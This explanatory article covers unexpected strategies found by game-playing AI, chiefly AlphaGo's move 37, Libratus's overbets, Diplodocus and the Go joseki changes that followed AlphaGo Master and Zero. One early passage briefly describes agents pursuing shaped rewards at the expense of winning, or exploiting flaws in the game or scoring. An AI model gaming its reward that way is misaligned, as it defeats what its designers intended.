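# Unexpected strategies in game-playing AI: AlphaGo's move 37, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

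## How game-playing agents learn, and what counts as an unexpected strategy

Programs that learn to play games have several times beaten strong human players with moves those players did not expect. The best-known example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. In 2017, a poker program called Libratus defeated top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em, in which a player may bet everything they have at any point. With $100 in the pot, a professional at the time would usually bet between $25 and $100, but Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Noam Brown, who led the team behind Libratus, as saying that professionals facing these bets with the second-best possible hand sat for five minutes wondering whether to call. Strong players already knew about such "overbets"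 but avoided them because they associated them with bad players. After the match, they began to use them.

The bet surprised the experts and turned out to be good, but it was hardly a new idea. To sort out cases like this, we need to know something about how a program comes to play the way it does, and to distinguish the different senses of "novel".

### Learning from the result of a game

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show the whole process. The squares here are numbered 1 to 9, left to right from the top. X holds two opposite corners, 1 and 9, O holds the centre, 5, and it is O's turn. A beginner may well take a third corner, say 3, which threatens the diagonal 3-5-7. X blocks at 7 and can now complete a line at either 4 or 8, and O can stop only one of them. Any of the four edge squares would have given O a draw with correct play.

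In reinforcement learning, the program, or *agent*, has to learn this by playing games, without anyone explaining it. It receives a *reward*, a number it is trained to maximize. Here the reward could be 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss, given only when the game ends. Training changes the agent's *policy*, the function that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. An untrained policy might give each of the six open squares a probability of one sixth, so the agent would choose one of the two losing corners one time in three.

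In *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, Michie (1963) described a learner of this kind that he first built from matchboxes and coloured beads. Each of its 304 boxes stood for one position, and each colour of bead for a move. The operator shook the box for the current position, and the bead that rolled to the front decided the move. After a win, the operator put back every bead used in the game with three more of the same colour, and after a draw with one more. After a loss, he left those beads out. If a box starts with four beads in each of three colours, every move has a probability of one third. One win raises the probability of the move played to 7 in 15, or 47%, while one loss lowers it to 3 in 11, or 27%. When Michie played a tournament against the machine in 1961, it opened only in a corner after 15 games and drew steadily after about 20.

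The method is crude, because every move in a lost game costs a bead, including the good ones. A *value function* spreads the credit more finely. It is a learned estimate of how likely a position is to lead to a win (or, where draws count for something, of the reward to expect from it). After each move the agent shifts its estimate for the earlier position a little towards its estimate for the later one:

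new value = old value + α × (value of the next position − old value)

Here α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose every unfinished position starts at 0.5 and α is 0.1. O takes the corner and loses. A lost game has the value 0, so the last position before the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.45. Over further games, the lower value spreads to earlier positions, until the position just after O's corner move is valued near 0, while the positions after the edge moves stay near 0.5. The agent then prefers the edge, though nobody programmed in the concept of a double threat.

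What an agent learns depends very much on its opponent. In *self-play*, the agent plays against current or earlier copies of itself. An early copy of X will often fail to block at 7, so O's corner move wins games and its value rises. Later copies block and then use the double threat, so the corner's value falls sharply. By then the agent needs to have tried the edge squares, but it might not try them for a long time if it always picked the move with the highest current value. Designers therefore build in *exploration*, which means that on some turns the agent tries a move that currently looks worse than another.

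*Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy the recorded actions of human players. If O took a corner in 70% of a thousand school games, the trained policy will take a corner about 70% of the time, and the fact that the corner loses won't change that. Designers can combine the methods. Google DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* describes training that began with thousands of expert games and continued with self-play.

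All of this happens before a match, but many programs also search ahead during play. A computer can run through every continuation of noughts and crosses, but a Go board has around 10^170 possible configurations by Google DeepMind's count. A Go program therefore has to search selectively, and it needs neural networks in place of matchboxes to estimate values and probabilities for positions that never came up in training. *Monte Carlo tree search* chooses a move by exploring many continuations and concentrating on those that look best. The policy gives each move a *prior probability*, its probability before any search, and the search tries moves with a high prior first. The value function scores the positions that the search reaches. In the noughts-and-crosses position, a policy copied from the school games would put most of its prior on the corners. A short search would find X's reply at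 7, the scores for the corners would fall, and the search would shift to the edges. A program that searches can therefore play a move that its policy had rated unlikely.

### What the reward leaves open

A reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing defines the goal completely but gives no information about how to reach it, such as whether to play corners or edges or to set up double threats. Two agents trained on the same reward can settle on different edge squares and draw equally well. Designers who want to give more guidance may use a *shaped reward*, which also gives credit for intermediate events such as earning gold, but the agent may then pursue those events at the expense of winning. An *exploit* is behaviour that earns reward or wins through a flaw in the game, the scoring or the opponent, in a way the designers did not intend.

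The reward does not always predict how a fully trained agent will play, even in a game that mathematicians have solved. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, tested one such case, the game of Nim. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy, known for over a century, is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave the opponent a position in which every column contains an even number of 1s. With heaps of 1, 3 and 5 (001, 011 and 101), the winning move is to reduce the 5 to 2 (010).

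Zhou and Riis trained agents on Nim by self-play. The agents mastered very small boards but not boards with ten heaps, although someone reasoning from the reward alone would have predicted perfect play. On larger boards, the policy picked good moves no better than random guessing, and the value function was equally poor at telling won positions from lost ones. Zhou and Riis attribute this mainly to the difficulty neural networks have in learning whether a count is odd or even. If even a small part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest doesn't indicate who is winning. A network that uses most of the board has therefore still learned nothing useful, and self-play has no partial success to build on.

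### Prediction, novelty and strength

Calling a strategy "novel" conflates three questions: whether strong players or the designers failed to predict it, whether it was new to expert practice, and whether it was good, once stronger programs or later players had examined it. An *unexpected strategy* is play that strong players or the designers had not predicted, whether or not it was new or good.

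In a hypothetical noughts-and-crosses club, members have always answered a corner opening by taking the centre. A visiting program takes an edge square instead. No member predicted the move and no club record contains it, so it passes the tests of prediction and novelty. It fails the test of strength, because X can now force a win by taking the centre. The move would still be weak even if a flustered opponent made a mistake and lost, or if the club talked about it for years.

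Libratus's overbets met every test except novelty. The same was true of the play of agents trained with M-FOS, a method for games in which the same players meet repeatedly. According to Dharna and colleagues, these agents surprised their designers by arriving at "extortion" strategies, which theorists had described at most a decade earlier in work the agents had no access to. Dharna and colleagues remark that, with slightly different timing, people could have recorded the same result as a machine's discovery. Novelty therefore depends partly on timing, and also on whose knowledge counts. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) distinguishes ideas that are new to an AI agent, to particular people, or to everyone. Every good idea is new to an agent trained purely by self-play, including those in beginners' books, so the test has to be whether an idea is new to expert practice.

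In *Towards Defining, Measuring and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications*, Yang and Tuzhilin (2026) drew much the same distinction between newness, surprise and value, and measured all three in a database of 94,565 chess games. They counted a move as new if no earlier game contained it, and as surprising to the extent that it differed from the moves players had usually made in that position. For value they used the score that the chess engine Stockfish assigned. Newness and surprise were moderately correlated (0.48), so they overlapped only in part. The correlation between surprise and value was −0.03, and between newness and value −0.15. These last two results are less firm, because Yang and Tuzhilin say they used Stockfish's score as it stood, and that score is high when White is winning, whoever made the move.

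The strength of a strategy can also depend on the opponents, and one with an obvious weakness can be the best available against the people actually playing. Diplodocus is a program that plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players may not talk to one another. When it played Germany, traditionally a land power, it built mainly fleets. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player quoted by Dharna and colleagues, found this extremely unintuitive because it left Germany's western border open to France. The strategy worked very well because most people playing France did not see a German fleet as a threat and so did not attack.

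### The evidence and its weak points

A sequence of moves that appears in no earlier game record is weak evidence of a new strategy. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and identified the first move in each game that made its sequence differ from all earlier ones. More than half of these moves came before move 10, and by move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every earlier recorded game. A Go move played later than that is almost certain to be unprecedented in this sense, even if it is ordinary. Showing that a move is novel in a more meaningful sense requires comparing the idea behind it with play in similar positions, and deciding which positions are similar takes judgement.

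Expert comments are the most direct sign that nobody had predicted a move, but they are selective because commentators write about striking moves. Yang and Tuzhilin ended up with 639 chess moves whose annotations clearly related to creativity, and 78% of those moves counted as creative. They do not conclude that most chess moves are creative. Collections of first-hand accounts are also selective. Dharna and colleagues, for example, gathered 26 stories because they were surprising, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how often trained agents surprise their designers.

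An expert's astonishment can also be misplaced. In the first game of his 1997 match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov could not make sense of the machine's 44th move. Deep Blue lost the game one move later, but Kasparov attributed the 44th move to "superior intelligence", according to *Man vs Machine*, a page on his website. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that one of Deep Blue's designers later blamed a glitch, which had prevented the computer from selecting one of the moves it had analysed, so it played a random one instead. Kasparov's website calls the bug alleged.

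Readers can learn from published training details what reward an agent received, whether it copied human games and how much self-play it had. But developers choose what to publish, and they have an interest in telling a good story. Google DeepMind's page gives move 37 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used" without explaining who or what estimated that chance. In *From games to biology and beyond*, the company's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), credits this "single creative play" with demonstrating the potential of AI. Even a complete account of the training would not explain why the agent chose a particular move.

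Researchers usually judge a move's strength by re-analysing it with a stronger engine. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to simulate 10,000 game patterns for each professional move and compare its winning chances with those of the engine's own choice. No panel of experts could do that for millions of moves. But the engine's mistakes can distort the evaluation, and Zhou and Riis cite research in which KataGo overlooked the best move in certain positions or proved vulnerable to opponents designed to attack it. An engine trained in much the same way as the program it evaluates may also share that program's errors. And a move that wins with an engine's follow-up may be useless to a person who cannot find that follow-up.

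*Adoption* is the later use of an agent's strategy by professional players in their own games. Its merit is that players stake their results on the strategy, but they may still copy one because it is in fashion or reject one they believe in. Shin and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts stayed with familiar choices when better ones were available. Zijlstra adopted Diplodocus's tactic of pushing for easily defended areas when under attack. He also suspects that experienced players, himself included, would get better average results with its all-in German opening, but he does not play it in full because he hates the idea of throwing away a game in which he would otherwise have done very well.

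## AlphaGo's move 37

AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, when it won all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui, though Fan won two of the five faster, informal games. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, studied the games against Fan before his own match and noticed inaccuracies in them. According to *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, an article from the Go school Go Magic, he was unsure only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. In Google's *8 years later*, Lee recalls thinking the match was a casual experiment and expecting to win easily. AlphaGo won the first game in Seoul on 9 March 2016. It played move 37, its best-known move, the next day, about an hour into the second game.

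### The position on the board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid, with Black going first. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy stone by occupying every point next to it along the lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and can only be captured together. Under the Chinese rules used in Seoul, players score the points their stones occupy or enclose, and White gets 7.5 extra points for going second. According to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a day-by-day log of the match, each player had two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods called byo-yomi.

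Territory is easiest to enclose near the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary. Players therefore count lines inwards from the edge. A stone on the third line secures territory along the side, while one on the fourth gives up some of that security for influence over the centre.

A *shoulder hit* is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The opponent usually pushes along underneath and takes some territory, while the player who made the hit gets a wall facing the centre. This trade is roughly fair when the enemy stone is on the third line and the hit is on the fourth. Against a fourth-line stone, the hit lands on the fifth line and every push underneath encloses an extra point, which teachers regarded as too much to give away. Go Magic explains that, to Go players, the move seemed to hand over the territory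 that a shoulder hit is supposed to reduce.

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Before move 37, Lee had a lone stone at Q11, on the fourth line of the right-hand side, in a largely open area. (Letters mark columns from left to right, skipping I, and numbers mark rows from bottom to top.) AlphaGo moved away from a group of its own stones in the lower half of the board and played P10, on the fifth line, diagonally below Lee's stone. Lee could push underneath at Q10 or turn upwards at P11. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an article on a University at Buffalo website, reports that he chose P11 because he felt he had to defend the upper side, and that he had to fall back two rows on the right in the endgame. He thought for nearly 15 minutes before replying, according to press reports from the day, though a later textbook chapter published by Manning gives 12.

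The move made more sense in light of AlphaGo's earlier moves, some of which had also looked odd. At move 13 it left the bottom of the board, where professionals would have extended first. At move 15 it played a *peep*, a threat to cut two enemy stones apart, which players normally save until much later. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, a blog post written on the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) argued that move 29 and then the shoulder hit made "the whole thing work". Black even ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

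### How AlphaGo chose its moves

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui. The researchers trained its networks in stages and then combined them in a search.

In the first stage, imitation learning, a neural network trained on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong players on the KGS internet server. On positions held back from training, the move the network ranked highest matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program.

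For the second stage, Silver and colleagues copied this policy and improved the copy by self-play. The copy received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no separate reward for capturing stones or enclosing territory. Its opponent was always an earlier version picked at random, because a policy that plays only its latest self can become too specialized in beating it. After 10,000 batches of 128 games, which took a day on 50 graphics processors, the new policy won more than 80% of its games against the original, which only imitated people.

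The third stage trained a separate "value network" to compute AlphaGo's value function. Silver and colleagues first tried training it on complete human games, but it memorized the results. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same winner, so the network could do well in training without learning to judge new positions. They then generated 30 million games by computer and took a single position from each. In each game, the imitation policy played the opening moves, the computer made one legal move at random, and the self-play policy finished the game. The network learned to predict the winner from the position just after the random move.

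That random move was meant to add variety, but it matters for move 37 because it led the value network to train on millions of positions that followed a move no sensible player would have picked. Most of those moves were presumably bad, and the network had to learn to recognize the exceptions.

During a game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation started from the current position and followed a path of moves for both players. At every step it took the move with the highest total of two numbers:

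score of a move = Q + bonus

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). When a simulation reached the end of the explored part of the tree, AlphaGo averaged two estimates of the position there. One came from the value network. For the other, a much faster and cruder policy played the game out to the end, taking 2 microseconds per move where the main policy network needed 3 milliseconds. The average then updated Q for every move along the path. When the search time was up, AlphaGo played the move that the most simulations had gone through. A move with few simulations can have a high Q by luck, so Silver and colleagues considered the number of simulations a safer guide.

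The bonus steers the search towards moves that it has tried less often than their prior probability suggests:

bonus = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

Here P is the move's prior probability, c is a constant that sets how much the search explores, and "total visits" counts the simulations through the position where the move is chosen. Silver and colleagues took P from the imitation policy rather than the stronger self-play policy, because AlphaGo played better that way. They suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play policy concentrates on a single best one. So AlphaGo first searched the moves a strong human would have considered, and evaluated the resulting positions with a network trained on self-play.

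### One in ten thousand

The figure that made move 37 famous, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, comes from AlphaGo's developers. A post on the blog of Google, DeepMind's parent company, gave the figure after the match, "based on our data". Fan Hui, who had become an adviser to the AlphaGo team, later attributed it to "AlphaGo's calculations" in a Google Arts & Culture feature. Together these statements suggest that the figure came from the imitation policy, the part of AlphaGo that estimated what a human would play. If so, the figure is the prior P, or something very close to it. It does not measure the move's quality or the chance that AlphaGo would choose it.

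The figure of about 1 in 10,000 is also less exact than it looks, because a network can be good at picking the likeliest move and still be unreliable about how rare the rarest ones are. A player choosing at random from the roughly 325 empty points would have played P10 about thirty times as often as the policy predicted, but very low probabilities are common in Go. The policy gives most of its probability to a handful of moves, so in any position a great many others get almost none, and nearly all of those are bad.

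AlphaGo predicted that a human was very unlikely to play move 37, and it used that prediction to decide where to search. The news article *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016) said the machine "knew" the move would make no sense to the people watching, but nothing in AlphaGo's published design represents what spectators would understand.

A hypothetical example shows how the search could choose a move with such a low prior. Suppose c = 5, the value used against Fan Hui, and P = 0.0001. If the search has made 100,000 visits in total and none to this move, the bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / 1, or about 0.16.

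Suppose the leading move has a prior of 0.5, 60,000 visits and a Q of 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Its many visits have reduced its bonus to 0.013, so its total score is 0.113. If the search counts the Q of an untried move as 0, the unlikely move scores 0.16 and gets the next simulation. Later choices depend on the simulation results.

| Visits to the unlikely move | Bonus | Score if Q turns out to be 0.20 | Score if Q turns out to be 0.05 |
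|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.279 | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.253 | 0.103 |
| 9 | 0.016 | 0.216 | 0.066 |

A mediocre move's score falls below 0.113 after its second visit, and the search returns to the favourite. A good move's score stays above 0.113 even when the bonus has almost vanished, so the move keeps collecting simulations as long as its Q holds up. To be played, it must still overtake the favourite's 60,000 visits. The match version of AlphaGo made this easier by extending its search whenever the most visited move was not the one with the highest Q, and by keeping the relevant part of the tree from one turn to the next and searching during the opponent's time.

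By the same arithmetic, the search could easily have missed the move. Against a rival move that scores 0.113, the bonus for an untried move with this prior is too small to get it selected until the search has made about 51,000 visits, so a search that stopped at 40,000 would never have tried it.

The real numbers in Seoul were certainly different. AlphaGo also adjusted the policy's probabilities before using them as priors, with a setting of 0.67 that Silver and colleagues call a softmax temperature. If that number is an exponent, as their notation suggests, a probability of 0.0001 becomes about 0.002 before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The search would then have tried the move far sooner than in the illustration.

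The program had also changed since it beat Fan Hui. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), a paper about a successor, compares the two versions. It describes their approach as similar, with separate policy and value networks. The Seoul version had trained for several months, and it ran on 48 of Google's specialized neural-network chips instead of 176 graphics processors. Its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) was 3,739, against 3,144 for the earlier version, which implies that it would win about 97 games in 100 between them. So the 2016 paper, which describes the earlier version, explains the kind of process that produced move 37, but its settings cannot be used to reconstruct the actual search.

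In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) used AlphaGo's published design to examine whether it was bound to play the move. Two copies trained from scratch would not necessarily have agreed, because training involves many random choices and self-play might never have explored moves of this kind. Even a single trained copy had some randomness in its search. Bailey also argues that the move must have had a high Q to make up for its low prior, which follows from the search rule. Bailey attributes the high Q to the value network, because the fast policy used to play games out had learned only from humans. This is plausible but less certain, since a policy that would never play P10 itself might still win most of the games it plays out from there.

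### From suspected error to praise

Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, 9-dan, was commentating in English. According to Manning's chapter, he placed the stone on his demonstration board, then took it off and looked around as if to check that he had the right point. He called the move very surprising. His co-commentator, Chris Garlock, said he had thought it was a mistake. On the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one user passed on a second-hand report that the Chinese champion Gu Li and other professionals had laughed at the shoulder hit.

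After AlphaGo won, Redmond praised the "great beauty" of its opening in Google's match log and called the game innovative. The next day he told the American Go E-Journal that he still didn't really understand "the mechanics" of move 37, the strangest move in that opening. He had praised the opening as a whole, and AlphaGo's win probably influenced his opinion.

Fan Hui also found the move odd at first, but he came to appreciate it sooner. He told a reporter that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. He said he had never seen a human play it, and he kept repeating the word "beautiful". Fan had played AlphaGo repeatedly over the previous five months, which made him unusually well placed to understand the move. He was also an adviser to its developers, so he was not a neutral judge.

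Lee said after the game that he was speechless, that he had never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo had played a nearly perfect game. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine calculating probabilities until move 37 changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

These reactions show that strong players had not predicted the move. They are weaker evidence that the idea was new, since every professional knew what a shoulder hit was and the surprise was its use on the fifth line at that point in the game. In March 2016, experts had little evidence about whether the move was good, except that it was part of a win by a program they could not yet assess.

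### Was the move decisive?

DeepMind has consistently treated the move as the turning point of the game. Hassabis told Google Arts & Culture that it "turned out to be the critical move" that helped AlphaGo win, and referred to its "decisive role". Google DeepMind also calls it pivotal on its own page. News coverage has repeated the claim. On the match's tenth anniversary in March 2026, the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that people had first taken the move for a mistake, but that it turned out to have decided the game.

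Later analysis with a stronger program supports part of this story. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (December 2019), published by the Go website AI Sensei, analyzes the game with KataGo, the engine that Shin and colleagues used in their study of professional play. It reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. So the professionals who suspected that the move was a blunder were wrong.

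KataGo's main developer has since described move 37 as less remarkable than earlier accounts did. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The engine's evaluation of the position hardly changes at move 37 or over the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good.

The 25% and the one in ten thousand differ because the two networks were predicting different things. AlphaGo's imitation policy estimated what a human would play, while KataGo's policy, learned from self-play, estimates which moves its own search will favour. The difference suggests that the move was unlikely mainly because of human habit. KataGo's developer sees no sharp tactics in the position that a program would need to calculate deeply. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves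 later, which modern networks do well without search. AlphaGo needed search to find the move because its policy was trained to imitate people who would not have considered it.

A flat evaluation is weaker evidence against the legend than it may seem. A strong engine's score already assumes good play, so even a brilliant move will leave it roughly unchanged if the engine had already found that move. Scores usually jump when someone makes a mistake. The claim that the move was decisive is doubtful because other moves were about equally good. If AlphaGo could have played elsewhere and kept the same winning chances, the win did not depend on P10.

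Observers disagreed about where Lee lost the game. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean 9-dan professional quoted in Google's log, blamed mistakes that Lee made in overtime. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* states that move 37 did not win the game, and cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. A professional on another broadcast could find almost no mistakes by Lee. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point, while professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead.

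The move may have affected Lee in ways that no engine can measure. He used a good deal of his two hours responding to it, and later had to play the final quarter of the game at a minute a move. The Buffalo article suggests that the move was a blow "in human terms" and compares it to the effect of Deep Blue on Kasparov, who played well below his usual level in that match. That is possible, but a surprising move can unsettle an opponent whether it is good or bad. If P10 helped to win the game this way, it was more because the move was strange than because it showed any deep insight about the board.

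Hassabis remarked that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random, but that a move is creative only if it is also effective. Move 37 passes this sensible test because it was a good move that top players of the time would have dismissed, though it was probably no better than several others available to AlphaGo.

### Lee's move 78

AlphaGo also won the third game, and with it the match. Lee played White in the fourth game, on 13 March. Go Magic estimates that AlphaGo was ahead by roughly ten points by the middle of the game. At move 78, Lee played a wedge, a stone placed between two enemy stones, which exposed several latent weaknesses in AlphaGo's position at once. AlphaGo answered badly, and its play became much worse. It resigned after move 180, giving Lee his only win of the match.

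Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" in the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Gu Li reportedly called it divine. Google put its probability at 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37's.

Doubts about Lee's wedge appeared within hours. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread started by apetresc (2016), a strong amateur noted that two professionals commentating on another broadcast had been unable to make it work against correct replies. Modern engine analysis supports this, and Go Magic reports that Black was still comfortably winning after move 78. Lee's move was therefore objectively worse than AlphaGo's move 37, but there is a stronger case that it decided a game, because AlphaGo could not solve the problem it posed.

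The search rule may partly explain why AlphaGo did not predict move 78. Every simulation began from the position on the board, where move 37 had been an option. But until Lee played it, move 78 was just one possible reply further down the tree, and its bonus depended on how many simulations reached that point. With 1,000 visits there and a prior of 0.0001, the bonus would be 5 × 0.0001 × 31.6, or about 0.016, a tenth of the figure in the earlier example. The search would then have used its simulations on more human-looking replies. This explanation is an inference from the published design, not from a record of what the program computed.

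It also explains only half of the failure. After the wedge was played, AlphaGo could devote its whole search to answering it, and still went wrong. The news report *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* gives Hassabis's explanation that the program made its mistake at move 79 but did not register it until move 87, having "thought it was doing well" until then. AlphaGo's evaluation was badly wrong for those eight moves, and searching more replies would not have been enough if the value network and the fast playouts misjudged the resulting positions.

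Two days later, in the fifth game, AlphaGo seemed to be blundering again when it made an exchange at move 58 that let a group of its own stones die. Fan Hui checked the program's data for his official commentary, *Challenge Match*, and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. He thought the choice foolish for anyone seeking the best move, but AlphaGo, playing White, was not behind. By move 68 its estimate had climbed above 70%, and it went on to win. The commentators could not have relied on these estimates to tell whether a strange move was a mistake, since the estimate had been just as high after move 79 in the game AlphaGo lost.

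## How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

At the end of December 2016, nine months after the match in Seoul, an account called Master began playing top professionals on Go servers. By 4 January it had won all 60 of its games. The account belonged to a new version of the program, AlphaGo Master, which beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. Its Elo rating was 4,858, more than 1,100 points above the Seoul version's. According to Andy Okun's report from Wuzhen, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, said at a forum during the match with Ke Jie that Master's networks had trained on games earlier versions had played against themselves, because no better data existed.

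Professionals studied Master's games and began to copy parts of them, most visibly in the corners. A *joseki* is a standard sequence of moves, usually in a corner, that players consider fair to both sides. Typically one player gets territory in the corner and the other gets stones facing the centre. Players learn joseki so that they don't have to work out the corner afresh in every game. But a joseki is fair only if players have valued the territory and the centre-facing stones correctly, and AlphaGo's evaluations often differed from theirs.

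### The early 3-3 invasion

Many games begin with a stone on a 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges. A stone there has influence towards the centre but leaves the corner open. The opponent can invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner, and usually survive. Players had known this invasion for generations but saved it for later in the game, because the invader gains only a small corner while the other player gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Such a wall is most useful when the board is nearly empty.

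Suppose White has a stone at D4, in the lower left, and Black invades at C3. White blocks on the lower side and Black extends up the left. In the textbook sequence, Black then plays under White's wall at D2, White blocks at E2, Black connects at C2 and White repairs the wall at F3. These four moves make Black's corner safe but also remove a weakness from White's wall.

AlphaGo left out the moves that finish the textbook sequence. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) explain that this makes Black's corner slightly less secure, but Black can still either escape along the left side or come back and finish the sequence, and White cannot prevent both. Black has taken the territory and given White only moderate influence. The traditional objection was therefore reasonable against the textbook sequence, but it became much weaker once someone found a better continuation.

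AlphaGo also seemed to value walls less than professionals did. In the "Magic Sword", a complicated family of joseki, it often took territory and let the opponent build a powerful wall. Baker and Fan say that it then played as if the wall were worth less than it looked, and that a wall without support could become a target. In another game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line for only four points of territory on the side. According to a Go proverb, there is only defeat on the second line, but the stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down White's influence from both ends.

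Baker and Fan also show a game in which AlphaGo gave up territory, letting White take three corners in exchange for influence across the whole board. Its reward favoured neither territory nor influence, and its value function assessed all the stones together. Professionals could copy a particular sequence fairly easily, but knowing when AlphaGo would have played it was much harder.

According to Michael Redmond, the professional who had commentated on the Seoul match, the invasion appeared early in only two of the 60 online games that made Master famous, but that was enough to shock professionals. In a later series of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, he counted about 40 with an early invasion. He said in the American Go Association's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017) that this version would invade "at any time when there is no urgent fighting going on".

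Professionals adopted it quickly. In April 2017, Baker and Fan knew of at least one professional who had tried the new version in an official game. By then, the Korean professional Kim Jiseok had also won a tournament game with AlphaGo's Magic Sword variation. An undated column from the American Go Association describes early 3-3 invasions as common in professional tournaments and says Ke Jie had played one as early as the third move. The columnist writes that a year earlier, any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one who tried it.

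The invasion was an old idea, but playing it so early and without the usual follow-up was new to expert practice. The evidence that this is good play is much stronger than the evidence for move 37 was in March 2016, because professionals have risked their own results on it and later programs have kept playing it.

### What AlphaGo Zero found without human games

Master had still learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned entirely by self-play, so it offers a rough test of how much human joseki knowledge was sound rather than habit.

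Silver and colleagues followed AlphaGo Zero's progress over three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. After ten hours its favourite corner sequence included a weak move. It then discovered several joseki that professionals use, and at 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion. Later it came to prefer a new variation. It understood ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

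A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within its first day of training.

*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke Jie as saying, after his defeat by Master, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". This seems too harsh, because AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, arrived at some of the same corner sequences that people played before it moved on to others. People had therefore found real solutions, though often not the best ones.

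### How much the openings changed

Lee Sedol said at an event in Seoul that "after AI, the core concepts of Go changed" (The Korea Herald, 2026). The longest historical study, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025), suggests a more modest change. It analysed 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves, and measured how far each period's mix of openings differed from the previous period's.

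This measure rose sharply in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Some rare openings returned, but no major new family appeared. A much larger upheaval came in the 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had dominated for centuries. Beheim also points out that programs trained without human games settled on the main openings people already used, so they had less to overturn.

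His results are compatible with the spread of the 3-3 invasion. The first two moves usually place one stone each in different corners, and the corner sequences, called joseki, come afterwards. A game can therefore begin traditionally and continue with a joseki that no professional would have played in 2015. The fall after 2018 means that the mix of openings was changing less from year to year, not that players had gone back to their old ones.

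### Whether professionals played better

Shin and colleagues used the 5.8 million professional moves and the KataGo evaluations described earlier to test whether the standard of play had changed along with the openings. They scored the quality of each move by comparing it with KataGo's own choice. If KataGo estimates a 48% chance of winning after the professional's move and 50% after its own, the professional's move loses two percentage points, and a smaller loss means a higher score. They measured novelty by how early in a game the first unprecedented move came.

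Move quality and novelty both rose after superhuman programs arrived. Quality improved by an average of 0.60 percentage points per move, with a further gain of 0.52 points for novel moves. A player makes about 25 of the first 50 moves in a game, so a gain of 0.6 points per move could add up to 15 points in KataGo's estimate of that player's chance of winning. Players would not win more often, though, if their opponents had improved as much. Beheim dates the increases that Shin and colleagues found to games played from 2018 to 2021.

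Professionals had seen AlphaGo's games before then, but they could not use AlphaGo itself, and that difference seems to matter. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), compared players' moves with a program's over time while allowing for differences between individual players. The gap between the players' moves and the program's did not close after AlphaGo's debut, but began to close when open-source programs became available and players could analyse positions they chose themselves.

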